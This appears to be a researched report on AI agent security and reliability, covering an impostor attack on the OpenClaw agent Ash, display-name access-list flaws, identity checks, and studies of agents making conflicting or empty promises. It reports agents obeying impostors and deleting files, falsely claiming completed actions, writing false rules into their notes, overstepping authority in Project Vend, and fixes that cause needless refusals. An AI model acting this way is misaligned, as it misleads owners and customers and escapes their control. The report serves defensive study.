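The researchers suggest putting the owner's fixed Discord number, as well as the name, into the agent's system instructions. They say this would partly solve the problem within Discord. It would need only one line in `AGENTS.md`, and Chris's number would then have been in the context when the attacker opened the new room.

The model would still have to make the comparison and act on the result, and OpenClaw's *System prompt* calls safety rules in the prompt only "advisory". An impostor could claim to be Chris, writing from a new account after losing the old one, and a model inclined to help might accept the claim.

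Having the software make the comparison would be safer. OpenClaw's *fix: restore discord owner hint from allowlists*, a change to the program's code and documentation, describes a setting, `commands.ownerAllowFrom`, that identifies the owner across all channels. The software checks the sender against this list and tells the model whether the message comes from the owner. The documentation also describes rules that give different senders different tools. If those rules had let only Chris's account use the shell and edit files, Ash might have believed the impostor and still been unable to delete anything.

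The documentation also describes a cruder defense that requires neither memory nor a judgment about identity. If the owner lists the rooms on a server where the agent may respond, OpenClaw by default denies access from any other room on that server. The attacker could still have opened a new private room, but Ash would not have answered there. However, Chris would have to add each new room by hand, and an impostor could still try an approved room once its earlier history was gone.

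All these settings need protection from the agent itself. Ash could edit its own instructions, and the attacker used this ability to reassign administrative access. If Chris's number had been in one of those files, anyone who gained control of Ash by another route could have replaced it with their own. Keeping the number in OpenClaw's configuration would help only if the agent could not edit it, which is hard to guarantee when the agent has unrestricted shell access.

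A fixed number also identifies an account, not the person using it. If someone had stolen Chris's Discord account, the number would have matched and the impostor would have passed the check. Sarti's message to Doug and Mira described this situation, and the agents had no independent way to verify it.

The number also can't identify anyone outside Discord. Ash accepted email as well, and a sender can forge an email address. On 5 February, Shapira had asked Ash to forge one, supposedly to test its technical skill, and Ash had refused. Chris would therefore need a reliable identifier for every channel through which Ash takes orders. Until one exists for email, the safest rule would have Ash refuse any emailed request to delete files or change its owner, even if Chris sent it.

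## Access lists that trusted names, and stronger checks of identity

Ash accepted an impostor because the model judged the sender by name and tone. OpenClaw also checks senders before the model reads their messages. For each messaging platform, the owner can use a list called `allowFrom` to set who may write to the agent. In 2026, security researchers showed that several of these lists could match a display name, so a renamed account could get past this check too.

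### Four published flaws

According to NVD (2026), the US government's database of software flaws, versions of OpenClaw before 2026.5.7 checked Discord senders by display name instead of account number, so an attacker could take the name of someone on the access list and use the agent with that person's access. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes the same flaw in the Slack integration, and GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes it in the integration for Matrix, another chat network.

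An attacker could exploit an earlier Discord flaw without using the exact name on the list. GitLab's *OpenClaw has a Discord `allowFrom` slug-collision authorization bypass* (2026) explains that OpenClaw reduced each name to a simplified form, or slug, which different names could share. For example, if the software ignored capitals and punctuation, "Ruth.K" and "ruth k" would produce the same slug. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026), the fixed version used account numbers where it could look them up and warned owners about names in their lists, but it still accepted name entries.

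The table's severity scores use CVSS, the usual ten-point scale. The Slack flaw's date and CVSS 3.1 score come from Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49027* (2026), and the later Discord flaw's CVSS 4 score comes from OSV's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* (2026).

| Flaw | Date listed | Severity | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord, colliding names (GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4) | 3 March 2026 | 6.5, medium (v3.1) | 2026.2.22 |
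| Slack, display names (CVE-2026-53823) | 12 June 2026 | 8.1, high (v3.1); 8.6, high (v4) | 2026.5.3 |
| Discord, display names (CVE-2026-53849) | 16 June 2026 | 8.6, high (v4) | 2026.5.7 |
| Matrix, display names (CVE-2026-53811) | 2 July 2026 | 8.8, high (v3.1) | 2026.5.7 |

The Matrix flaw has a higher CVSS 3.1 score than the Slack flaw only because it was rated as also letting an attacker disrupt the agent's service. OSV gives 2026.5.3 as the first fixed version for Slack but also lists 2026.5.3-1 as affected, so 2026.5.7 or later is the safer choice.

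To use any of the three display-name flaws, an attacker needs an ordinary account on the platform, and the owner must have listed someone by name. For Slack, SecureLayer7's *OpenClaw Slack allowFrom Authentication Bypass via Mutable Display Names* adds that the attacker must belong to the workspace and know or guess a listed name. In a company, any employee could try the name of whoever runs the agent. Lists of only account numbers appear to have been safe, since the Slack and Discord advisories recommend using them until the owner upgrades.

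MITRE's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. On 17 June, CISA listed no exploitation of the Discord flaw but rated its possible technical impact as total.

### How a name became an account number

OpenClaw had tried months earlier to stop matching people by name. *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*, a change to its code, made stable identifiers the default on Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams, Mattermost and IRC. Owners who wanted to match by name had to turn on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. OpenClaw's *Slack* (2026), a setup guide, dates the change to 24 February. The change also corrected the project's sample configurations, which had listed people as "alice", "bob" and "steipete", so owners who followed those samples would have had lists of names.

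Even after the February change, the software still looked up the account behind each entry in a Slack list when the gateway started. This lookup is probably why Slack and Discord remained vulnerable until the May releases. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* describes how an attacker could exploit such a lookup. Suppose Ruth has listed herself as "Ruth". Colin renames his Slack account "Ruth" and waits for the gateway to restart. The software searches for a user with that name, finds Colin's account and adds its number to the list. After that, it compares account numbers, and Colin's matches. He could presumably change his name back and keep his access until the next lookup.

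SecureLayer7 gives a simpler explanation, in which the software compares the name on each incoming message with the list. But it also presents `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` as part of the May fix, when the setting had existed since February, so the startup explanation fits the code's history better. If the startup explanation is right, an owner who sees the software comparing account numbers cannot conclude that the check is sound, because the software may have obtained those numbers from names.

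### Why the mistake kept coming back

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 OpenClaw advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April. It assigned 119 of them to the layer that receives messages from chat platforms. OpenClaw supported 15 platforms, and each integration had its own code for checking senders. A closer study of 35 advisories found 13 in which an integration used a changeable name or handle to decide whom to admit. The platforms' documentation explains which identifiers are permanent, but the developers of each integration chose separately and often picked a readable identifier instead of a permanent one.

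Nextcloud Talk, for example, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name. OpenClaw checked the access list for the ID and, if that failed, for the name. The fix removed the name from the matching function, so any other code that still relied on a name match would cause a build error. The project's tests had not exposed the flaw because developers had written them to confirm that name matching worked. One Telegram test checked that the agent accepted a listed username, and the fix reversed it to check that the agent did not.

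Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. The findings published in June support this. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that the security engineer Philip Garabandic used an AI-driven tool to look for repeats of OpenClaw's past flaws. VPNCentral reports that the tool found the mistake in Slack, Discord, Matrix, Microsoft Teams and the messaging app Zalo after the project had fixed it in Telegram. OSV's *Mutable Display Name Binding in Zalo allowFrom Policy* (2026) rates the Zalo flaw at 8.6, the same as the Discord flaw. IANS calls all five flaws critical, but the databases rate four of them as high, one level lower.

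Separate code is only part of the explanation, because Matrix had the flaw twice. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) describes an earlier form, fixed in version 2026.2.2. A Matrix address has a user part and a server part, like an email address, and the software accepted either a matching user part from any server or a matching display name. The February change covered six platforms but left the startup lookup in place.

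Owners know their colleagues' names but rarely their account numbers, which is probably why names keep returning to access lists. If a configuration accepts names, the software, including any shared code, has to work out which account each name refers to. It is safer to look up the account once, let the owner check the result, and keep only the number. OpenClaw's repair tool for Telegram looks up the number behind each listed username and rewrites the list. But Telegram users can give up a username, and someone else can then claim it. If that happened before the owner ran the tool, the list would permanently contain the wrong person's number.

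### Failures in code and failures of judgment

The Slack and Matrix advisories, and the Discord advisory reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, all state that the flaw "does not change OpenClaw's trusted-operator model". Under that model, the gateway's logged-in operators remain trusted, along with installed plugins and programs the owner deliberately allows to run on the machine. The project treats the name flaws as vulnerabilities because they let outsiders get past the access list. It does not promise to contain anyone the list has admitted. This is consistent, but it means one wrong entry can give a stranger everything the agent would do for a trusted colleague.

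OpenClaw orders its defenses as "Identity first", "Scope next" and "Model last". The owner decides who may talk to the agent, then limits where it can act, and assumes that people can manipulate the model. OpenClaw describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

The name flaws were in the identity step, where ordinary code made the error before the model saw the message, so changing the model would not have helped. Developers can reproduce this kind of error reliably and fix it with an update. When Ash obeyed the false Chris, the model made the error, and a different model might have refused. Fixing the name flaws would not have corrected Ash's judgment. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection (hostile text that the model treats as instructions) unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox, so it might not count Ash's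 mistake as a vulnerability.

A failure in code can mislead even a careful model, because the model has good reason to obey a message that the software labels as the owner's. A wrong entry in the access list also applies in every session, whereas an impostor who relies on persuasion may have to start again in each one.

### What an impostor has to obtain

Owners can establish who is asking in several stronger ways. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, though some serve different purposes and work best together.

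| Check | What an impostor must obtain | Does it work across platforms? |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | The name | Yes, and so does the forgery |
| Stable identifier | Control of the account, or a way to forge messages from the platform | No, each platform has its own |
| One-time pairing | The owner's approval of the wrong account, or control of an approved one | No, the person pairs once on each platform |
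| Login token | The person's login, a token that is still valid, or a false link between accounts | Yes, where the person has linked an account to the login |
| Confirmation on a second device | The account and the device, or a careless approval | Yes, if the device does not depend on the chat platform |
| Signed delegation | A valid delegated token, or the tokens needed to request one | Yes, at any service that trusts the issuer |

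A stable identifier takes a different form on each platform. Discord uses a long number, while OpenClaw uses a full address such as `@ruth:example.org` for Matrix. In its February change, OpenClaw classed email addresses in Google Chat as changeable, though they look stable, and told owners to use the platform's user ID instead.

The identifier is only as reliable as the proof that the message came from the platform. Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories about OpenClaw accepting incoming platform requests without properly checking their cryptographic signatures. Someone who can forge such a request may be able to put any account number in it.

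OpenClaw's *Discord access control* describes groups that an owner can define once and use on every platform. The owner still has to enter each member's Discord and Telegram identifiers separately, as with account links.

#### Pairing

With pairing, the owner doesn't have to look up account numbers, because the gateway sends each unknown sender a code for the owner to approve. According to a March 2026 version of OpenClaw's pairing guide, the codes have eight characters and expire after an hour, and each channel can have at most three pending requests.

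An attacker can get a code by writing to the agent, but must then persuade the owner to approve it. How much pairing proves about the sender depends mostly on how the sender gets the code to the owner. If a request arrives under the name "Ruth" and the owner approves it on sight, the owner has no more evidence of who sent it than the display name. If the owner phones Ruth and she reads out the code, the owner has good evidence that she controls the account.

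Approval normally lets a sender talk to the agent without making them its owner, but OpenClaw's *Pairing CLI* describes an exception. If no owner is on record when someone approves a sender's code from the command line, the software makes that sender the owner, who can run restricted commands and approve dangerous actions. Later approvals do not add or replace owners, so someone setting up an agent should pair their own account before a colleague's. The browser interface has a separate checkbox for granting ownership.

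Approval of a pairing request carries over from one session to the next, but dismissing a request only removes it and does not permanently block the sender. Colin can ask again the next day, and his request will look new unless the owner remembers him or has written down his account number.

#### Login tokens

The agent's software can use a login token to connect a person's accounts on different platforms. It sends Ruth a link to her company's login page, where she signs in outside the chat. The login server gives the software a signed token that identifies her, and the software can then record that her Slack account belongs to her company login. If she signs in the same way from Discord, the software can recognize her on both platforms without comparing names. OpenID Connect, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines this kind of login.

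The linking step also needs protection. Colin could request a link from his Slack account and send it to Ruth with a plausible excuse. If she signs in, the software may attach Colin's Slack account to Ruth's login. One defense is to show a code on the page after she signs in and require someone to type it into the chat that requested the link. Colin would then have to get the code from Ruth as well.

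#### A second device

Pairing and logins establish identity before a request arrives, sometimes months before. For dangerous actions, the software can check identity again before carrying them out. Suppose someone using Ruth's Slack account tells the agent to delete its memory files. The software holds the command and sends a description of it to an app on Ruth's phone, where she approves or rejects it. Someone who has taken over only her Slack account cannot complete the action.

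The approval has to go by a separate route. OpenClaw's Matrix integration can post an approval request as an ordinary chat message, which the approver answers with a reaction. This is convenient, and it protects the owner when other people or hostile text prompt a command. It protects the owner much less if an attacker controls their Matrix account, because the attacker can react to the message too.

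The person also needs to see what they are approving. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact request and, where it can, to the files named in the command, but it does not trace everything a script might load as it runs, so an approved script could do something the request didn't show.

### A token that names the person and the agent

Even after the agent's software has identified Ruth, the service that holds the customer file needs a way to recognize that the agent is acting for her. If the agent uses Ruth's own login, the service cannot distinguish her actions from the agent's. OAuth is a widely used system for granting software limited access to accounts. Its token-exchange standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693 in 2020, provides for a token that identifies both Ruth and the agent.

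Suppose Ruth asks the agent to read the file. The agent's software sends the login server her token, called the subject token, and one that identifies the agent, called the actor token. It also specifies the service and permission it needs. If the server's rules allow the request, the server returns a new token. Its fields might be as follows, with the standard's short names in the left column.

| Field | Meaning | In this case |
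|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Who issued the token | The company's login server |
| `sub` | Whose authority the agent is using | Ruth |
| `act` | Who is acting for that person | Ruth's agent |
| `aud` | Which service should accept the token | The customer file store |
| `scope` | What the token permits | Reading customer files |
| `exp` | When it expires | Ten minutes from now |

The server signs these fields, so the file store can detect any change to them. The store can then apply rules based on the combination of fields. For instance, it might let Ruth delete files herself but never let an agent delete them for her. It can also record that the agent read the file on Ruth's behalf.

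The standard calls this arrangement delegation. If a token lets one party act as another without naming the first, it is called impersonation, even when the server has approved it. Ruth's original token can also contain a `may_act` field that identifies who may act for her, so the server can refuse an exchange requested by any other agent. If the agent hands the task to a second agent, the new token can list both. Under the standard, services must base access decisions on Ruth and the agent currently acting, and earlier agents in the chain are listed only for information.

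This would stop Colin even if he fooled the model. When he writes from a Slack account called "Ruth", the software has no login token for that account and cannot obtain a delegated one. The model might agree to send him the file, but the file store would refuse the request. This only works if the software chooses the token based on the sender's verified identity. If it used a token stored for the real Ruth, Colin would get her access.

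Anyone who steals a delegated token can use it until it expires, unless the server ties it to a secret key held by the agent's software. The token shows that the server let the agent read customer files for Ruth, but not that she wanted this particular file at this moment. A hostile document could still lead the agent to misuse a genuine permission, so it remains useful to give the token a narrow scope and a short lifetime.

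### Standards work in late 2026

RFC 8693 standardizes token exchange but does not settle what an agent's identity should refer to. The name in the `act` claim could stand for a product, one owner's installation or a single session. A service operator who wants to block one misbehaving agent needs to know which of these the name identifies. Agents that run on a schedule may also need a new token when nobody is present to sign in.

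The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agent identity in 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how to apply existing identity standards and practices to agents. The project would take place at NIST's cybersecurity center, which works with companies to build reference designs from commercially available technology. NIST released the draft on 5 February, and the draft lists 2 April as the deadline for comments.

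On 17 February, NIST launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes it as potentially the most consequential federal effort on autonomous AI so far. NIST also requested information on agent security, with responses due by 9 March. Neither a draft proposal nor a request for information requires developers to change anything.

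The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the program entry for a conference talk on 10 November. The talk's subtitle, "Public Feedback and Next Steps for NIST", suggests that the work was still at an early stage. An owner setting up an agent in late 2026 can use OAuth and OpenID Connect, but still has to decide how to apply them to an agent that takes instructions through several chat platforms.

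### Stolen accounts, extra steps and lost anonymity

If someone takes over Ruth's Slack account, it will still pass the number check, its pairing will still be valid, and any link to her company login will still work. Stronger binding could make the theft worse, because one stolen login might open the agent on every linked platform. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, as does a quick way to remove an account, and a separate device can protect the most dangerous actions.

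An agent can also safely use its memory of a user's past behavior to demand more proof of identity. If Ruth has used the agent for a year and has never asked for customer data, a sudden request for all of it at night is a reason to ask for confirmation. But the agent should not skip a check because a request looks familiar, and even relaxing one is risky, because an impostor can imitate Ruth's usual behavior.

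Every extra step also takes the user's time, so by default OpenClaw lets an agent with a trusted single operator run commands on the host machine without asking for approval. The project describes this as an intentional choice about user experience. That may be reasonable for one person experimenting at home. In a shared workspace, Ruth could require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending data to outsiders or changing the owner. If the agent asked her to approve every file it read, she would probably stop reading the requests.

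Stable identifiers add much less work, because the owner looks up each number only once. `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` is therefore harder to justify, except as a temporary measure while an owner converts an old list. OpenClaw does not treat a report as a vulnerability if it shows only that an owner turned on such a setting, but its `openclaw security audit` command warns owners about lists that still contain changeable names.

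Linking accounts can also compromise privacy. If someone uses a pseudonym on Discord and their legal name on Slack, a link reveals to whoever runs the agent that both accounts belong to the same person. A leaked configuration file would reveal this to others. If the agent also merges the two histories, it may mention something from one account in a conversation on the other.

Most requests don't require linking a person's accounts. An agent that answers questions in a public room needs no identity check, and one that remembers a Discord user's preferences only has to recognize the same Discord account. Accounts need to be linked only if the person wants history or authority to carry over between them, so the software can wait until they ask. OpenID Connect lets a login server give each service a different identifier for the same person, so that two services cannot match their records by comparing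 identifiers. The agent's operator can still see the link, because the operator holds the table that connects the accounts.

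## Promises that conflict or cannot be kept

An agent that knows who is writing to it can still promise the same thing to two people. Suppose Ruth's agent also sells used office equipment and has one projector left. On Monday, Maya asks about it on Slack, and the agent promises to hold it for her until Friday. An hour later, Tom asks about it by email. The email session has no record of the Slack conversation, and the stock list still shows one projector, so the agent promises it to Tom as well. Each promise was reasonable given the information in its session.

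Promises conflict when the agent cannot fulfill all of them. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment by six elements: the debtor who made it, the creditor who can hold the debtor to it, the action, the condition that triggers the action, the time allowed, and whatever would release the debtor. The condition can determine whether two promises conflict. If the agent had told Tom that he could have the projector only if Maya failed to collect it by Friday, it could have kept both promises. Comparing promises in pairs can miss a conflict. If the agent has two projectors and promises one each to three customers, it can keep any two of the promises but not all three.

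Rentals add dates to the problem. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *OutfitterBench*, test for conflicts in a simulated shop that rents out camping equipment. Let $S(t)$ be the number of units the shop can supply on day $t$. Booking $i$ takes $q_i$ units from pickup day $p_i$ until return day $r_i$, and the units then need $g$ days for cleaning. The bookings conflict if, on any day $t$,

$$\sum_{i:\; p_i \le t < r_i + g} q_i > S(t).$$

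The test needs a count of the stock and a list of what the agent has promised. It doesn't need any of the conversations.

### One record for every channel

Ruth could give the email session the Slack transcript. The agent would then have to find Maya's hold among the other messages and work out whether it still applied. Compaction might already have removed the hold. Maya's messages would also be in the context while the agent answered Tom.

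A reservation record needs only one row for Maya's hold, with the item, her customer number, the quantity and the expiry date. Before promising the projector to anyone, the agent calls a reservation tool. The software subtracts existing holds from the stock, then either adds a row or refuses. The agent makes the promise only if the tool reports success. When Tom writes, the tool refuses, and the agent can offer him a place in the queue without knowing who Maya is. (A fuller ledger of commitments would also cover who may cancel them.)

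The record has to be kept outside the individual sessions. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, gives each conversation its own virtual machine. A list of holds stored on one machine would be no use to the others.

The software also has to check the stock and reserve the item in a single step. Suppose Maya and Tom write at the same time. Both sessions read the stock list, find one projector and spend several seconds composing a reply. Sharing the transcripts would not prevent the conflict, because neither contained a promise when the agent read it. *S-Bus* (2026) calls this a structural race condition, in which two agents read the same version of shared data and the second writes to it without rereading it after the first has changed it.

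Khan (2026) gives a travel example in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. A booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, but the booking agent still reserves a flight for the 14th. In tests with GPT-4o, agents acted on outdated data in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the task. Khan designed the tasks at both extremes to produce those results, so those two figures do not indicate how common the problem is in practice.

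Databases have long prevented such races by locking data while someone uses it or by checking at the end that nothing has changed. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that locks suit agents badly because a slow agent would hold them for its whole task and block every other agent that needed the same data. In Khan's tests, locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while checking at the end added about 8% on one task and no clear cost on the others. A reservation tool should cost less than a task-long lock because the software locks the record only while it adds a row.

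### Records that an agent reads and ignores

The software has to block promises that conflict with the record, because an agent may read the record and still make one. Huang and colleagues had seven models run the rental shop for 200 simulated days, with a fresh session each day. Booking records carried over, and the agent could leave notes for the next day. But when the agent confirmed a booking, the software did not check whether the equipment would be available.

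GPT-6.1 Sol, the most profitable of the seven, double-booked its only long-running lantern. On day 78, it accepted a booking for days 90 to 92. On day 82, it looked up that booking, then accepted a second one for days 89 to 92, which it described as supportable. It noticed the conflict on day 88 and tried but failed to renegotiate. The customer with the second booking collected the lantern, and the shop cancelled the first booking and paid compensation. A longer memory would not have helped, because Sol had the first booking in its context when it accepted the second.

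The record must also cover every way stock can be rented. Sol promised a tent for days 83 to 86 but did not restrict walk-in rentals, which the software handled automatically. A walk-in customer rented the tent on day 81, and it was not ready again until day 85.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treated a promise it had made as evidence that the promise could be kept. A booking needed three chairs, and the agent correctly counted only one as available, because the others were due back that day and would need cleaning. It then saw that the booking was already confirmed, concluded that the shop must allow same-day reuse, and wrote this false rule in its notes for the next session. The chairs were still being cleaned when the customer was due to collect them.

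For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program called Calendar, which accepted a booking only if it predicted no conflict. Calendar fulfilled about 92% of its bookings, excluding customer cancellations. That was better than five of the seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 91%, but below Sol's 96%. Calendar could not predict every late return or cleaning delay, and it served fewer bookings than any model. Each model had only two runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. Even so, a check like this would have stopped Sol from accepting the second lantern booking, and Sol could still have made the commercial decisions at which it beat Calendar.

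### Discounts and policies in Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with employees over Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, according to Anthropic's account of this first phase. Claudius then let many other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount if staff made up 99% of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point. After further discussion, it announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it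 was offering them again within days.

The discounts conflicted with the new policy and with Claudius's instructions to run the shop profitably, but not with each other, so Claudius could honor every code at a loss. It also made at least one promise it could not keep. On 1 April, while claiming to be human, it told customers it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

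Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December account of the second phase, describes a more successful shop. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, a tool for setting itself reminders, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links and collect payment before ordering. Before quoting a price or delivery time for a new product, it had to check both with its research tools. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

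Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, whose job included limiting discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. Over the same period, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

Cash, the new manager, was nearly replaced by a human because of a false claim about a vote. While employees were voting on a name for the manager, someone called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius apparently confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's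 overseers had to step in. Verifying account numbers would not have prevented this, since the employee did not need to impersonate anyone. Claudius could have tested the claim about other people's votes only by checking it against a count.

In two other cases, the agents offered things they had no right to promise. They were ready to fix a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also began negotiating with an employee it wanted as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. Andon Labs later put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco store, and Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so their wages do not depend on Luna's promises.

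### Poor memory or eagerness to please

In its first account of the problems, Anthropic cites learning and memory as "substantial challenges" and speculates that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. In the later account, Anthropic attributes many of the problems to that training.

Poor memory is most plausible as an explanation for the return of the discount codes. If Claudius never wrote the new policy in its notes, or did not look it up, it would not have known about the policy when the next customer asked for a code. But Claudius may equally have had the policy in its context and given in when someone asked nicely. Neither account shows which happened.

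Most of the other concessions did not require Claudius to forget anything. When a customer pointed out that it was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it free, Claudius kept the price. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost.

More memory might even have increased the discounts. When customers cited discounts that Claudius had given to other people, they supplied history it might otherwise have lacked, and it conceded more. An agent that tends to give in to customers would have more precedents to follow if it had a complete record of every conversation.

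Seymour Cash's record also suggests that eagerness to please caused more of the bad promises than poor memory did. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had explicit authority to refuse requests, yet it approved most of them, and some of the shop's generosity shifted from discounts to refunds and credits. It is harder to say how much each change helped, because the model, the instructions and the tools all changed during the project, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals.

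Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They help with both problems because the agent must look up the facts, instead of relying on memory, before it can agree to a request.

### When a company has to pay for its chatbot's promise

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an early example of a company having to pay for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The airline's chatbot said that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline later refused to refund the difference.

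Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Barry Sookman (2024), a legal commentator, considers the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. Contract disputes over chatbots may follow. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law-journal article, discusses a February 2026 forum post about a customer who placed an order worth more than £8,000 after a chatbot offered them 80% off.

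The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. On that reasoning, Tom would not have to find out whether Ruth's agent had promised the projector to someone on Slack. He would still have to show that relying on the promise had left him worse off.

### Promises with nothing behind them

Some promises fail without conflicting with any other. If a chatbot runs only when the user writes to it, it cannot keep the promise "I will remind you tomorrow." Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, which they define as a promise to do something after the current turn that the agent's tools and runtime provide no way to do. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user. A developer can detect an empty commitment immediately by comparing the reply with the agent's configuration,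 whereas the failure to keep a promise that the agent could have kept becomes apparent only later.

Such a promise can be impossible to keep for three reasons. In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the action, as when it offers to email a summary without access to email. In a temporal failure, the action is due when the agent will not be running, and the agent cannot schedule it. In an agentive failure, the agent promises that someone else will act, for example that a colleague will call back, but cannot pass on the request.

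When a suitable tool does exist, a promise counts as anchored only if the agent calls the tool in the same turn. "I'll remind you at 9" is anchored if the agent also creates the reminder. Without that call, the promise exists only in the transcript. The call creates a record outside the conversation, so the reminder will go off even if every later session starts with an empty history. The study also counts false claims of completed action, such as "Reminder set" when the agent has set none.

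The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They gave each one to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in five setups with different tools. The table gives the share of replies that contained an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false claim when the model had a general assistant's instructions but was not told when it would run or what it would remember.

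| Tools available | Failed replies, four small models |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools, a scheduler and reminders | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and memory across sessions | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, the failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. GPT-6.1 Sol, the one frontier model in the study, failed in 4.4% of replies. Most of its replies stated that it could not do what the user asked, and none in any setup falsely claimed that it had completed an action.

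Requests to remember something for next time produced the most failures. The small models without tools failed on 82% of them, averaged over general-assistant and customer-support instructions. If a user says "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish" and the agent agrees, the user may not repeat the warning in the next session, when the agent will have no record of it. Even with a memory tool, 10.4% of all replies falsely claimed to have saved something.

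The agent's role affected what it promised. When small models without tools played a utility company's support agent, 27.3% of their promises were that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% when they played a general assistant. Once the support agent could pass requests to staff, it could keep such promises, and none counted as empty.

The 45.9% figure probably overstates the rate in ordinary use. More than half of the requests came from templates, and the small models failed on those about twice as often as on requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the replies, including its own, and tended to flag replies that human reviewers considered acceptable. Removing those false alarms, without adding the failures it missed, would still leave a rate of at least 31.5%. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, Tang and colleagues estimate fewer than one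 empty promise per thousand replies, mostly because users rarely asked chatbots to do anything later.

### Three fixes and their cost in refusals

The researchers tried three ways to reduce these failures. The simplest adds a few facts to the model's instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." A "capability card" goes further and tells the model to call the right tool immediately or admit that it cannot help. The most elaborate method checks each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail.

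All three can make a model refuse requests it could have fulfilled. The table gives the changes for the four small models in percentage points. Needless refusals cannot occur in the setup without tools, because the agent cannot fulfill any of the requests there.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
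| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The facts reduced failures in every setup except the one with a scheduler. In the setup with memory, for instance, the failure rate fell from 28.8% to 22.6%. A model that learns it cannot act between messages can stop promising to do so, but that knowledge does not make it use a scheduler. The card removed most failures in the setup without tools, but with a scheduler it made models decline reminders they could have set. The share of feasible requests they needlessly refused more than doubled from 6.9%.

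Checking and rewriting has the best balance in this table, but it requires another pass over every reply and cannot add a missing tool call. If the model promises to remember an allergy but does not save it, the rewritten reply drops the promise, and the allergy remains unsaved. With a memory tool available, this fix raised needless refusals by 5 points. A better version might have the model make the missing call, but the study did not test one.

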